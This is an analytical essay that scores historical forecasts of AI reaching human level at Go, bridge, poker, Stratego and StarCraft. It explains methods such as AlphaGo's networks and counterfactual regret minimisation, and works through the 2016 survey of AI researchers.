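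A bet made in 1997 shows how quickly Go programs improved. That year Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach amateur 1-dan. John Tromp, a computer scientist who played just below that level, thought their answers too optimistic and bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. Tromp won the bet in December 2010 by beating The Many Faces of Go 4–0. In a rematch thirteen months later, in January 2012, a program called Zen beat him 3–1.

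### Right date, wrong method

In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had built Deep Blue, predicted that engineers could use brute force to build a champion-level Go machine within ten years. He thought Go programmers were repeating the mistake of chess programmers, who had spent years trying to make programs reason like people and had made rapid progress only after switching to brute force.

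Hsu based his argument on combining Deep Blue's alpha-beta pruning with null-move pruning, which tests what would happen if a player passed. If the position is still good after a shallow search, the program looks no further. He estimated that the two methods together reduce the effective number of moves to consider at each step to about its fourth root. For Go's 200 moves that is about 3.8, fewer than the six or so for Deep Blue in chess with alpha-beta alone. A machine as fast as Deep Blue could then look 12 plies ahead in Go.

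Judging the final positions required the most computation, because the program might have to search up to a million further positions from each one to find out which groups would survive. Hsu therefore needed a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He expected a hundredfold gain from modern chips, another from running 480 of them in parallel, and a third from ten more years of Moore's law.

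The prediction came true in nine years, a signed error of −1 and a wait ratio of 0.9. But the winning program, AlphaGo, did not use Hsu's method. Deep Blue had searched thousands of times more positions in chess than AlphaGo did in Go (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). Hsu had also doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part, and AlphaGo relied on one. He was right that Go didn't require programmers to spell out human expertise and that much more computing power would help. He gets full credit for the date, but the score doesn't measure how much of his reasoning was sound.

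### The show of hands and Coulom's ten years

In June 2012, three years and nine months before AlphaGo beat Lee, the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated Alan Turing's centenary. Some 33 winners of its Turing Award were due to attend. Ken Thompson recalled how optimistic others had been about chess around 1980, and was pessimistic about Go. The moderator then asked for a show of hands on how long success at Go would take, starting at 90 years and going down in steps of ten. A fair number of people chose ten years. Only one man chose less, and the audience laughed.

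Nobody can score the episode properly, although it has become an example of experts failing badly at prediction. "Ninety years" could mean "within 90 years" or "about 90 years from now". If it meant "within 90 years", everyone who raised a hand was right. Some people who expected a quick result may have raised their hands at "ten years" and seen no reason to raise them again. Many never raised their hands, either because they expected no success within a century or because they had no opinion. Thompson's warning had also just given the audience a reason not to look optimistic.

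The man who predicted less than ten years mentioned progress in analysing facial expressions, though the connection to Go must have been hard to see at the time. AlphaGo later used a related tool, the convolutional network, which CNRS News describes as a way to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image.

Coulom's forecast is clearer. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. A reporter asked when a program would win without a handicap, and Coulom said "maybe ten years", adding that he didn't like to make predictions. It took two years, which gives a signed error of −8 years and a wait ratio of 0.2. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto were more cautious that summer. They noted that progress had slowed in the past few years and expected programs to match the best players "eventually". Schaeffer and Müller no longer said "many decades",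 but they gave no date.

### Networks that propose and judge

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections.

The policy network proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves from games by human experts until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%. The search could then concentrate on a few plausible moves out of the 200 or so available. The network then improved by playing copies of itself and adjusting to favour moves that led to wins.

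The value network learned from the self-play games to estimate which side would win from any position. Go programmers had lacked such an evaluation function, and with it the search no longer had to rely only on playing every line to the end.

Levy had been right that experts could not explain their judgement, but AlphaGo's policy network learned from the moves they had played, without needing explanations. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against the best other programs, and it also beat them after giving them four free moves.

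### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo behind closed doors in October 2015 against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional. AlphaGo won 5–0. Both Fan and the match referee, Toby Manning of the British Go Association, had expected Fan to win.

DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, along with a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the past decade. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* included several predictions for the match. Schaeffer said he would bet on Lee Sedol. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience, and noted that chess machines had begun beating grandmasters eight years before one beat Kasparov. But he thought AlphaGo might reach the top within a year or two. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Lee Sedol was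 confident of winning.

These doubts had some basis. Fan ranked only about 600th in the world, and DeepMind's engineers agreed that the version he had played would have lost to Lee. But AlphaGo had five months to improve between the two matches. Forecasters on prediction websites were more confident in AlphaGo than most of the experts were. On the eve of the match, those on Good Judgment Open gave it a 65% chance and those on Metaculus 64%. For this one event, those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.12 and 0.13, while Hajin Lee's 50% scores 0.25.

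AlphaGo won 4–1 in March 2016. In the second game it played a move so unusual that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in the right place. In May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017 instead of 2016. AlphaGo's three straight wins over Ke in May 2017 were too few to prove that it was the better player, but in October DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by self-play and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke. By the chess rating formula, that is a lead of about 360 points. To match AlphaGo Zero, Ke would have needed to win nearly nine in ten games against the version that had just beaten him. Moving the date to 2017 adds a year to every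 signed error, which makes Hsu's forecast exact and Hut's wrong by 80 years. AlphaGo Zero's results don't settle whether AI had met a stricter milestone in the 2016 survey, which limited the program to about as much practice as a human champion gets.

### Did AlphaGo come a decade early?

Silver and Hassabis wrote in January 2016 that experts had expected a victory over a top professional to take at least another ten years. Hassabis still said in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the victory came a decade before many experts thought possible. Manning also recalled a general feeling that it would take "another 10 years or so". Many people clearly held this view, but the programs' measured progress pointed to an earlier date.

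*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that algorithms tend to improve in small steps that form a fairly smooth curve. Go programs improved by about one stone a year over the long run. The program Zen reached 5-dan on the Go server KGS in 2012, when the world's best players were roughly five stones stronger.

years needed = 5 stones / 1 stone a year = 5

predicted year = 2012 + 5 = 2017

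An error of two stones in the gap would move this date to 2015 or 2019. A larger gap is quite possible, because server ranks are inflated. In the comments on *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), the blogger accepted a reader's estimate that 5-dan on the server was equivalent to only 3-dan in European tournaments.

The rate is also uncertain. According to the blog post, Zen rose from 1-dan in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012, or 1.3 ranks a year. At that rate, it would close a five-stone gap by 2016. But computer-go.info reports that Zen reached 3-dan in 2009, which would make the rate 0.7 ranks a year and the predicted date about 2020.

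Games against professionals provide a check that doesn't depend on server ranks. The table gives the handicaps with which leading programs won.

| Date | Professional | Program | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | Myungwan Kim, 8-dan | MoGo | 9 stones |
| February 2009 | Chun-Hsun Chou, 9-dan | MoGo | 7 stones |
| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan | Zen | 4 stones |
| March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda, 9-dan | Crazy Stone | 4 stones |
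| March 2015 | Cho Chikun, 9-dan | DolBaram | 4 stones |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol, 9-dan | AlphaGo | none |
| March 2016 | Koichi Kobayashi, 9-dan | Zen | 3 stones |

Most of these are single games, and MoGo won only one of its four against Chou at seven stones. Still, the handicap fell by three stones from 2009 to 2012. At that rate, the remaining four stones would have gone by 2016, the year AlphaGo won. But progress nearly stopped after 2012. In March 2014, extrapolating from the average rate since 2009, 0.6 stones a year, would have given a date of about 2021, and the previous two years showed no improvement at all. Coulom made his ten-year estimate during this pause, and it was reasonable given how his own program was doing.

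The philosopher Nick Bostrom also wrote in 2014 that programs were gaining about one rank a year, and concluded that they might beat the world champion in about a decade. This implies a gap of about ten ranks, more than twice what the four-stone games suggested. His rate was about right for the long run, and most of his error came from overestimating the gap.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objected to the "decade early" claim after the match with Fan. He knew of no rigorous effort to find out what experts expected, and argued that the claim rested on a few selected opinions, such as Coulom's. Others had expected faster progress. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, had extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years. In early 2015 Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on poker programs, who expected it within five years.

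Brundage also argued that the trend had reflected what small teams could do with modest equipment. Zen ran on a 20-core server in February 2016, while AlphaGo, built by a Google laboratory, had used about 1,200 processors against Fan. At a gathering about a year earlier, game AI experts had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. Levy explained his own error in a similar way, saying he had not allowed for Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, taking up the problem.

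AlphaGo therefore arrived about when the trend up to 2012 implied it would, and perhaps five years earlier than the slower trend of 2014 implied. It was a decade early only compared with what some well-known people in the field had said. But the trend doesn't explain the sudden jump in strength. AlphaGo could beat the other programs even after giving them a four-stone handicap, so it made at least four years' worth of ordinary progress in one step, after a period when the others had barely improved.

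| Forecast for Go | Made | Year named | Signed error | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | about 1994 | 2035 | −19 | 0.54 |
| Hut | 1997 | 2097 | −81 | 0.19 |
| Foresight Exchange, 50% point | 1997 | about 2016 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Schaeffer and Müller, "many decades" | 2001 | 2031 or later | −15 or worse | 0.5 or less |
| Hsu | 2007 | 2017 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Yamashita's trend | 2011 | 2015 | +1 | 1.25 |
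| Trend from Zen's 5-dan rank | 2012 | 2017 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Coulom | 2014 | 2024 | −8 | 0.2 |
| Bostrom | 2014 | 2024 | −8 | 0.2 |

The Foresight Exchange and Zen entries were calculated in hindsight from figures available at the time. In the table, "many decades" means at least thirty years. As in chess, the people who extended a measured trend did best. Experience building the programs helped less than it had in chess, since Hsu and Yamashita were nearly right while Coulom and Müller, who also wrote Go programs, were much too pessimistic.

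### Shogi

Shogi, or Japanese chess, is between chess and Go in size because players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. In 2001 a champion shogi program still seemed a few decades away. By 2014 Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto rated the best programs as strong professionals, and in the spring of 2017 the program Ponanza won both its games against Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, one of the most prestigious in shogi. If "a few decades" means thirty years, the forecast was 14 years too late, with a wait ratio of 0.53. Ponanza was a specialised shogi program, but later that year DeepMind's AlphaZero learned shogi, chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules.

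## Bridge, poker and Stratego, 1990 to 2026

AlphaZero could learn chess, shogi and Go by one method because both players see the whole position. Players in card games don't, and programs for those games were still very weak in the mid-1990s. The bridge champion Bob Hamman said in 1994 that bridge programs "would have to improve to be hopeless". The poker champion Howard Lederer expected to beat any existing program after five minutes' play. Both remarks appear in *GIB* (Ginsberg, 2011), a paper that dates from 2001.

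Several well-informed people then predicted that bridge programs would be world-class within a few years, while two leading researchers doubted that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. A poker program beat top specialists in 2017, but there is still no public record of a bridge program beating a world-class pair at the complete game.

### Zia Mahmood's million pounds

Bridge has two stages. In the auction, the four players take turns bidding, and the side with the highest bid promises to win a certain number of the 13 tricks. In the card play, one member of that side, the declarer, tries to keep the promise. The declarer plays both their own cards and their partner's, which lie face up on the table.

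Zia Mahmood, whom many regarded as the world's best bridge player, offered £1,000,000 to the first person to produce a program that could beat him and his partner. Tech Monitor reported the offer and wrote that judgement and psychology, two important parts of the game, were "near impossible to duplicate on a computer".

The offer is usually dated to 1990, but it must be older, because Wignail discussed it in a New Zealand newspaper article, *Can computers play bridge?*, in May 1989. Derek Rimington, an English bridge expert and programmer, had compared a computer's choices with the players' on some deals from a televised game that Mahmood had just won. On one deal, Mahmood's side bid six spades and failed by a trick, while the computer, bidding both hands, reached six diamonds, which would have succeeded. On another, the computer missed a winning line that the English expert Tony Forrester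 had found. Rimington advised Mahmood to take great care. Wignail thought the challenge was very unlikely ever to take place.

Unlike Levy's chess bets, Mahmood's offer did not require anyone to stake anything against him. It therefore implies no odds and shows only that he considered the risk small.

He changed his mind because of GIB, a program by Matthew Ginsberg of the University of Oregon. Earlier bridge programs had imitated people by trying to recognise a standard technique in each deal. GIB used a method that David Levy had proposed in 1989:

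1. Deal the unseen cards at random 50 to 100 times, keeping only layouts that fit the bidding and play so far.
2. Solve each layout as if all four hands were face up.
3. Play the card that does best on average across the layouts.

In 1998 GIB joined 34 of the world's best card players in a contest of 12 difficult problems and finished 12th. The same year it played 14 deals against Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg and lost by only 6.4 IMPs (international match points, the unit of team scoring). Mahmood then withdrew his offer. Gross (2017), in *Bridge*, dates the offer to about 1992 and the withdrawal to four years later, but that would be before GIB had played in a serious tournament.

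Fourteen deals are far too few to show who is better. Ginsberg gives the standard deviation of a single deal, a measure of how far luck moves the result, as about 5.5 IMPs. Over a match, this grows with the square root of the number of deals:

standard deviation over 14 deals = 5.5 × √14 ≈ 21 IMPs

He also estimates that the world's best players are about 2 IMPs per deal better than an average club player, who would therefore lose a match of this length by 28 IMPs on average. Even so, about 15% of the time the club player would do at least as well as GIB did. The gap between an expert and the very best is only about 0.5 IMPs per deal, and a match would need nearly 500 deals to reveal it reliably.

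People close to the field were hopeful all the same. In 1997 Chip Martel, a computer scientist and bridge champion, expected GIB to be the best player in the world in about 2003, and in 2001 Ginsberg judged the work "roughly on schedule". After the 1998 computer championship, Alvin Levy wrote in *The Baron Barclay/OKbridge World Computer Bridge Championships II* that expert play might still be "a few years off". Jonathan Schaeffer wrote in 2001 that Mahmood might eventually have lost his money if he had left the offer open.

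Martel's forecast now has a signed error of at least +23 years and a wait ratio of at least 4.8 (29/6). Schaeffer said "eventually" without giving a date, so that forecast has not been refuted.

### Bidding and the NooK match

GIB was weakest in the auction, where players bid in an agreed code to describe their hands to their partners. In one common system, an opening bid of "one no-trump" shows a hand of moderate strength with cards spread fairly evenly across the suits. The rules require partners to explain their code to the opponents, so bidding is a narrow and rather public form of communication.

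GIB relied on a database of several thousand bidding rules. For each plausible bid, it used the database to predict the rest of the auction, then simulated the card play and compared the results. An error in the database could make a bad bid look good, because GIB predicted that its opponents would make the same error.

After GIB, the strongest programs were Jack and WBridge5, which together won 16 of the 18 World Computer-Bridge Championship titles listed from 2001 to 2018. Only programs took part, so the results don't show how close they were to the best human players. Gross wrote in 2017 that the programs had not reached world-class level but were "not that far off".

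Gold Coast Congress' *Silicon versus carbon* (2023) evidently also dates from 2017, since it described Ke Jie's defeat by AlphaGo as recent. It guessed that a deep learning system would beat the best bridge players in "significantly less than 20 years". It said that all the technical pieces already existed and that the main difficulty was finding someone rich and keen enough to pay for the work. The forecast runs to some time before 2037, so it is not yet due.

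In March 2022 the forecast seemed to have come true early, though in a challenge that left out the auction. Brogan reported in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* that NooK, a program by the French start-up NukkAI, had outperformed eight world champions. According to ZME Science (2022), the challenge consisted of 800 deals in 80 sets of ten, with contracts fixed in advance. NooK and the champions each played against a pair of robots rather than each other. The robots were the best available but weaker than human experts, and NooK won 67 of the 80 sets.

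Noam Brown, who had helped build the poker program Libratus, objected to the headlines in a post that Fortune (2022) reproduced. NooK had not bid, which he called "the hardest part", and it had not had to play with people, who adapt. He considered bridge an unsolved challenge for AI. NooK's score is good evidence of champion-level card play against fixed opponents, but it does not measure skill at the communication that bridge also involves.

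Researchers still use the older programs as benchmarks. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested its bridge agents against WBridge5, which won its first title in 2005. Versions of the agents that searched ahead scored between 60% and 73% against versions that did not, but neither this comparison nor the one with WBridge5 involved world-class human players.

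### Why hidden information defeats ordinary search

GIB's original method had a flaw that faster computers could not remove. Suppose a declarer can follow a safe line that succeeds in 80% of layouts, or can delay and later guess which opponent holds a missing queen. The program tests both plans on layouts that it deals with every card face up, so it always finds the queen, and delaying appears to succeed 100% of the time. At the table the guess is right about half the time, so the program has given up an 80% chance for a 50% one. *Monte Carlo Methods* points out that such a program never chooses a play to gain information, because its calculations assume that the information will be available anyway.

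To remedy this, Ginsberg had GIB search for a single plan that works in as many layouts as possible. On the 12 problems from the 1998 contest, this raised GIB's correct answers from 5 to 11. In ordinary play, where such deals are less common, it gained only about 0.1 IMPs per deal.

Poker presents a deeper difficulty, because a program can't work out the best move in one branch of the game while ignoring the others. In chess, a position is worth the same however the players reached it, so a program can evaluate it separately from the rest of the game. In poker, whether to call a bet depends on how often the opponent would make the same bet with a weak hand, which depends on the opponent's whole strategy, including how they would play cards they don't hold.

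Koller and Pfeffer add in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* that a player with hidden information usually has to act partly at random. Any predictable strategy gives information away, and programs are especially vulnerable because an opponent can test a program repeatedly to find the pattern. The usual chess methods always pick one best move, so they can't produce a random strategy.

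The theory of games with hidden information also developed later. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) note in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* that Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that games like chess have a solution, and that John von Neumann published a more general theorem in 1928 that covers hidden information. The gap in practical methods was longer, since programmers had the basic search algorithms for chess in the 1950s but no efficient algorithm for games with hidden information until 1992.

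### How a bluff follows from arithmetic

Kuhn poker, which dates from 1950, is simple enough to show why players bluff. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. A player can pass or bet one more chip, and the other player can call a bet or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

Suppose Ann has the queen and passes, and Bob bets. He is equally likely to have been dealt the jack or the king. He always bets the king, and he bets the jack with probability b. Betting the jack is a bluff, because it loses if Ann calls. Folding costs Ann one chip. Calling wins her two chips if Bob has the jack and loses two if he has the king:

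Ann's average result from calling = (2b − 2) / (1 + b)

This equals −1, the same as folding, when b = 1/3, so Ann can't gain by changing her response if Bob bluffs one time in three. If he never bluffed, she could safely fold every queen, and his king would win only her first chip. If he bluffed half the time, she would lose only 0.67 chips on average by calling, so she would always call and catch his bluffs.

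Bob can calculate this figure without knowing anything about Ann. He does not have to look confident or notice that she is nervous. A similar calculation shows how often Ann should call. If she starts by passing with every card, she should call with the queen one time in three.

People who play against such a strategy may still feel that it understands them. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, Billings, Burch and colleagues describe an experienced player who lost a 1,000-game match and remarked that "the bot has me figured out now", although the program kept no model of its opponents.

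### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Kuhn poker has 12 decision points, few enough to solve by hand. For real poker, programmers use counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from 2007 that finds equilibrium strategies through self-play. It builds on a simpler procedure called regret matching.

In regret matching, a player works out after each round how much better each alternative would have done. The player adds these differences, called regrets, to running totals, and in the next round chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total. Actions with negative totals are not chosen unless no total is positive, in which case all actions are equally likely.

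Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the procedure. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The figures in each group of three are for rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

| Round | Probabilities | Player throws | Opponent throws | New regrets | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | rock | paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | scissors | rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
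| 3 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | paper | scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| 4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | | | | |

In round 1, rock loses to paper and scores −1. Paper would have drawn, scoring 1 more, and scissors would have won, scoring 2 more. The player therefore chooses scissors with probability 2/3 in round 2.

The return to equal probabilities in round 4 is a coincidence of these throws. The probabilities normally keep moving, but their average over many rounds approaches the equilibrium if the opponent learns in the same way. After these four rounds, the average is still 21% for rock and 42% for scissors.

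Counterfactual regret minimisation applies the same idea at every decision point of a larger game. A decision point, or information set, is defined by what the player can see, which in poker is their own cards, any shared cards and the bets so far.

1. Give every action at every decision point an equal probability.
2. Have the strategy play against a copy of itself, and calculate the average winnings from each action at each decision point.
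3. Subtract the average winnings from the current mix of actions. The result is the action's regret.
4. Multiply the regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to this point. The player's own earlier choices don't count, as if the player had been trying to get there. This is the "counterfactual" part.
5. Add the result to the running total, set new probabilities by regret matching, and return to step 2.
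6. After many rounds, use the average of all the strategies.

Suppose Ann has the queen again, and at some stage Bob bets every king and half his jacks, while Ann calls half the time. Calling is worth −0.67 and folding −1, so her current mix is worth −0.83 and the regret for calling is 0.17. The cards and Bob's choices lead here with probability 1/4, so the procedure adds about 0.04 to the total for calling and subtracts the same amount from the total for folding.

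As Ann calls more, Bob's bluffs start to lose chips and he bluffs less. Ann then does better by folding, which makes bluffing profitable again. Over many rounds, Bob's average rate of bluffing approaches one in three, even though nobody has told the program about bluffing.

The memory the method needs grows only in proportion to the number of decision points. Earlier methods that compared complete strategies soon became impossible to use as games grew, because even a six-card game with 288 decision points has more than 10⁸⁶ complete strategies.

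### "Unlikely that we will ever be able to do so"

By the mid-1990s Koller and Pfeffer had built a system that solved small poker games far more efficiently than earlier methods. Ginsberg saw it as a reason for optimism about poker. Koller and Pfeffer were less hopeful. In 1997 they wrote of solving huge games such as full-scale poker that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so". Bowling, Burch and colleagues quoted that sentence in their 2015 paper *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, which announced a solution to one form of Texas hold'em.

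The first step had been to solve a smaller game and use the solution to play the full one. In 2003 Billings and colleagues shrank two-player hold'em by a factor of 100 billion by putting similar hands into six or seven groups and removing some of the betting. Their program played over 7,000 hands against Gautam Rao, one of the best online players. Rao finished slightly ahead, but not by enough to rule out luck. He told the researchers that once they added opponent modelling, "it will kill everyone". The researchers also thought modelling would "almost certainly be necessary" for a program to surpass all people.

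In 2008 Polaris, a program from the University of Alberta, won what Bowling and colleagues call the first meaningful match against poker professionals. Meanwhile researchers were solving larger and larger simplified games exactly or nearly so. The largest had 3.9 million decision points in 2005 and 38 billion in 2012. Two-player limit hold'em, in which the size of each bet is fixed, has 13.8 trillion once equivalent hands are merged. Extending the trend from 2012 gives a date for solving it:

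growth = log₁₀(38 billion / 3.9 million) / 7 years ≈ 0.57 powers of ten a year

remaining gap = log₁₀(13.8 trillion / 38 billion) ≈ 2.6 powers of ten

predicted date = 2012 + 2.6 / 0.57 ≈ 2016.5

The solution came in January 2015, about a year and a half sooner. Koller and Pfeffer had no such trend to extend in 1997, ten years before counterfactual regret minimisation appeared.

Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant of the method that resets negative regret totals to zero. An action that has long done badly can then return as soon as it does well, without first offsetting a large negative total. The calculation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each, equal to about 900 years of work for a single core.

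The result is not quite a perfect strategy. An opponent who knew it completely and never made a mistake could win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because luck would hide so small an edge for a lifetime. They imagine somebody playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. The standard deviation of one hand is about 5 big blinds, and 1.64 standard deviations is the usual threshold for 95% confidence:

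smallest detectable edge = 1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

The strategy also settled some old arguments by showing that the dealer has an advantage of 0.088 to 0.090 big blinds per hand, and that a player opening the betting should almost never just call.

Koller and Pfeffer's forecast failed after 18 years if "full-scale poker" includes two-player limit hold'em. Billings and colleagues had already used the phrase for that game, which has a full deck and all the betting rounds. But it is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ for the limit game before merging equivalent hands, and most people play poker with more than one opponent. If the phrase means these larger games, the forecast still stands, although programs turned out not to need a complete solution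 to win.

### Libratus, a 4-to-1 underdog

In 2015 Claudico, a no-limit poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to four leading professionals. Its successor, Libratus, built by Tuomas Sandholm and his student Noam Brown, began a 20-day match against four specialists in two-player poker in January 2017. *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017) reports that betting sites offered odds of between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against Libratus, which imply that it had about a 17% to 20% chance of winning.

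Libratus won, so these probabilities have Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.69. The betting sites could base their odds on Claudico's defeat, but Libratus was two generations newer and had computed its strategy with about 15 million core-hours on a supercomputer.

The professionals underestimated Libratus too, as one of them, Jimmy Chou, admitted around the halfway point (Spice and Allen, 2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*). Libratus was then $459,154 in chips ahead after 49,240 hands, or about $9 a hand. It won about $18 a hand over the remaining 70,760 hands and finished $1,766,250 ahead. To reduce luck, the organisers gave each deal to two professionals with the cards reversed, so that Libratus played both sides of it.

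Chou said that whenever the players found a weakness, it was gone the next day. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Sandholm explains that each night an algorithm identified the holes in Libratus's strategy that the professionals had been exploiting and repaired the three most important. The program was correcting its own play rather than trying to exploit its opponents' habits. Billings and colleagues had therefore been wrong, at least about two-player poker, that a program would need opponent modelling to surpass the best players.

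The same month, researchers in Alberta and Prague reported that their program DeepStack had beaten professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em over about 44,000 hands, which could have given bettors a hint. DeepStack recalculated its strategy at every decision and used a neural network to estimate how later play would turn out. But unlike the four players who faced Libratus, not all of DeepStack's opponents specialized in the two-player game.

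With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, still beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. It developed its basic strategy by self-play, using a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, and searched a limited distance ahead during the game. The six-player game was closer to ordinary poker than Libratus's match, but it was not a tournament like the World Series of Poker, which researchers were asked about in the 2016 survey.

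| Forecast for bridge or poker | Made | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martel: GIB the best bridge player in about 2003 | 1997 | not by 2026 | signed error at least +23, wait ratio at least 4.8 |
| Gold Coast Congress: program beats best bridge players in well under 20 years | 2017 | not by 2026 | not yet due |
| Koller and Pfeffer: solution of full-scale poker unlikely ever | 1997 | two-player limit game solved in 2015 | wrong only on the narrow reading |
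| Billings and colleagues: opponent modelling almost certainly necessary | 2003 | Libratus won without it in 2017 | wrong |
| Trend in solved poker games (calculated in hindsight) | 2012 | 2015, against 2016.5 | signed error −1.5, wait ratio 0.67 |
| Betting sites: 17% to 20% for Libratus | 2017 | Libratus won | Brier score 0.64 to 0.69 |

### Stratego and the programs of 2026

Stratego has much more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges an army at the start and may not learn the rank of an enemy piece until hundreds of moves later. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the number of possible states as about 10⁵³⁵, far more than in Go or no-limit hold'em.

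No dated forecast for Stratego seems to have survived. The closest thing is a recollection by Thorsten Jungblut, who owns the Stratego website Gravon. He said in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that many players used to think no program would ever be real competition for people, or even reach the top ten. The paper presented DeepNash, a DeepMind program that reached third place on Gravon. Before DeepNash, the former world champion Vincent de Boer had never seen a program come close to beating an experienced player.

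DeepNash learned by self-play and did not search ahead during games. In a game like Stratego, simple self-play tends to cycle, as each new strategy beats the last and then loses to another. DeepNash's training countered this by penalising strategies for moving too far from a reference strategy. Once the strategy had stabilised, it became the new reference and the process started again.

Third place was short of superhuman play, but a stronger self-play program, reported in late 2025, surpassed the best human players. The forecast of "never" was wrong by 2022 if the milestone is a place in the top ten, or by 2025 if it is beating the best player.

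*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports similar success in an online war game that combines hidden information with real-time play. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the game's public ladder. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 (74%) and 32–18 (64%). It trained for seven days on four graphics processors.

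In 2026 specialised programs play better than the best people at two-player poker, Stratego and Generals.io, and have beaten professionals at six-player poker. Bridge is the exception. Lack of money is a less convincing reason for this than it was in 2017, because a week on four processors can now be enough for a complicated game of hidden information. Unlike the others, a bridge program must share information with a partner whose cards it can't see, through bids that the opponents are entitled to understand.

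## StarCraft and the 2016 survey of AI researchers

Most of the forecasts about chess, Go and cards came from individuals who volunteered them. In May and June 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked hundreds of machine learning researchers the same questions. They asked when AI would manage 32 tasks, including StarCraft, poker and telephone banking. Because the answers included probabilities and dates, they can be scored more fully than earlier forecasts, although the StarCraft question shows how much wording can affect the result.

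### What the researchers were asked

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 authors of papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. Respondents and non-respondents were similar in seniority, gender and country. Each respondent was asked about only four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, so most of those who forecast StarCraft or poker had probably never worked on that game.

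Some respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Others gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers to both versions. The table shows them for six game tasks and for telephone banking, the one task that plainly requires dealing with people. The last column gives the medians in the published paper.

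| Task | 10% chance (years) | 50% chance (years) | 90% chance (years) | Chance within 10 years, other phrasing | Paper's median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 70% | 3.6 |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | 90% | 3 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2 | 5 | 10 | 70% | 6 |
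| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40% | 6.6 |
| Do telephone banking as well as human operators | 3 | 6 | 10 | 40% | 8.2 |
| Beat the best Go players with only as much practice as they have had | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 10% | 17.6 |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 5 | 10 | 15 | 50% | 8.8 |

The paper's medians differ because Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves from both phrasings. The scores below use the 10%, 50% and 90% columns, as the later scoring of the survey did.

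For six of these seven tasks, people who were asked for a probability gave more cautious forecasts than people who were asked for a year. The gap was largest for Go. People asked for a year gave an even chance of success within 8.5 years, while those asked for a probability gave a 10% chance within ten. The 8.5-year forecast puts the milestone around the end of 2024, and the paper's combined figure puts it around 2034, so the survey can look wrong or not yet testable depending on which figure is used. Across all 32 tasks, the median respondent considered either 16 or 28 more likely than not within ten years, depending on the phrasing of the question (Grace, 2017).

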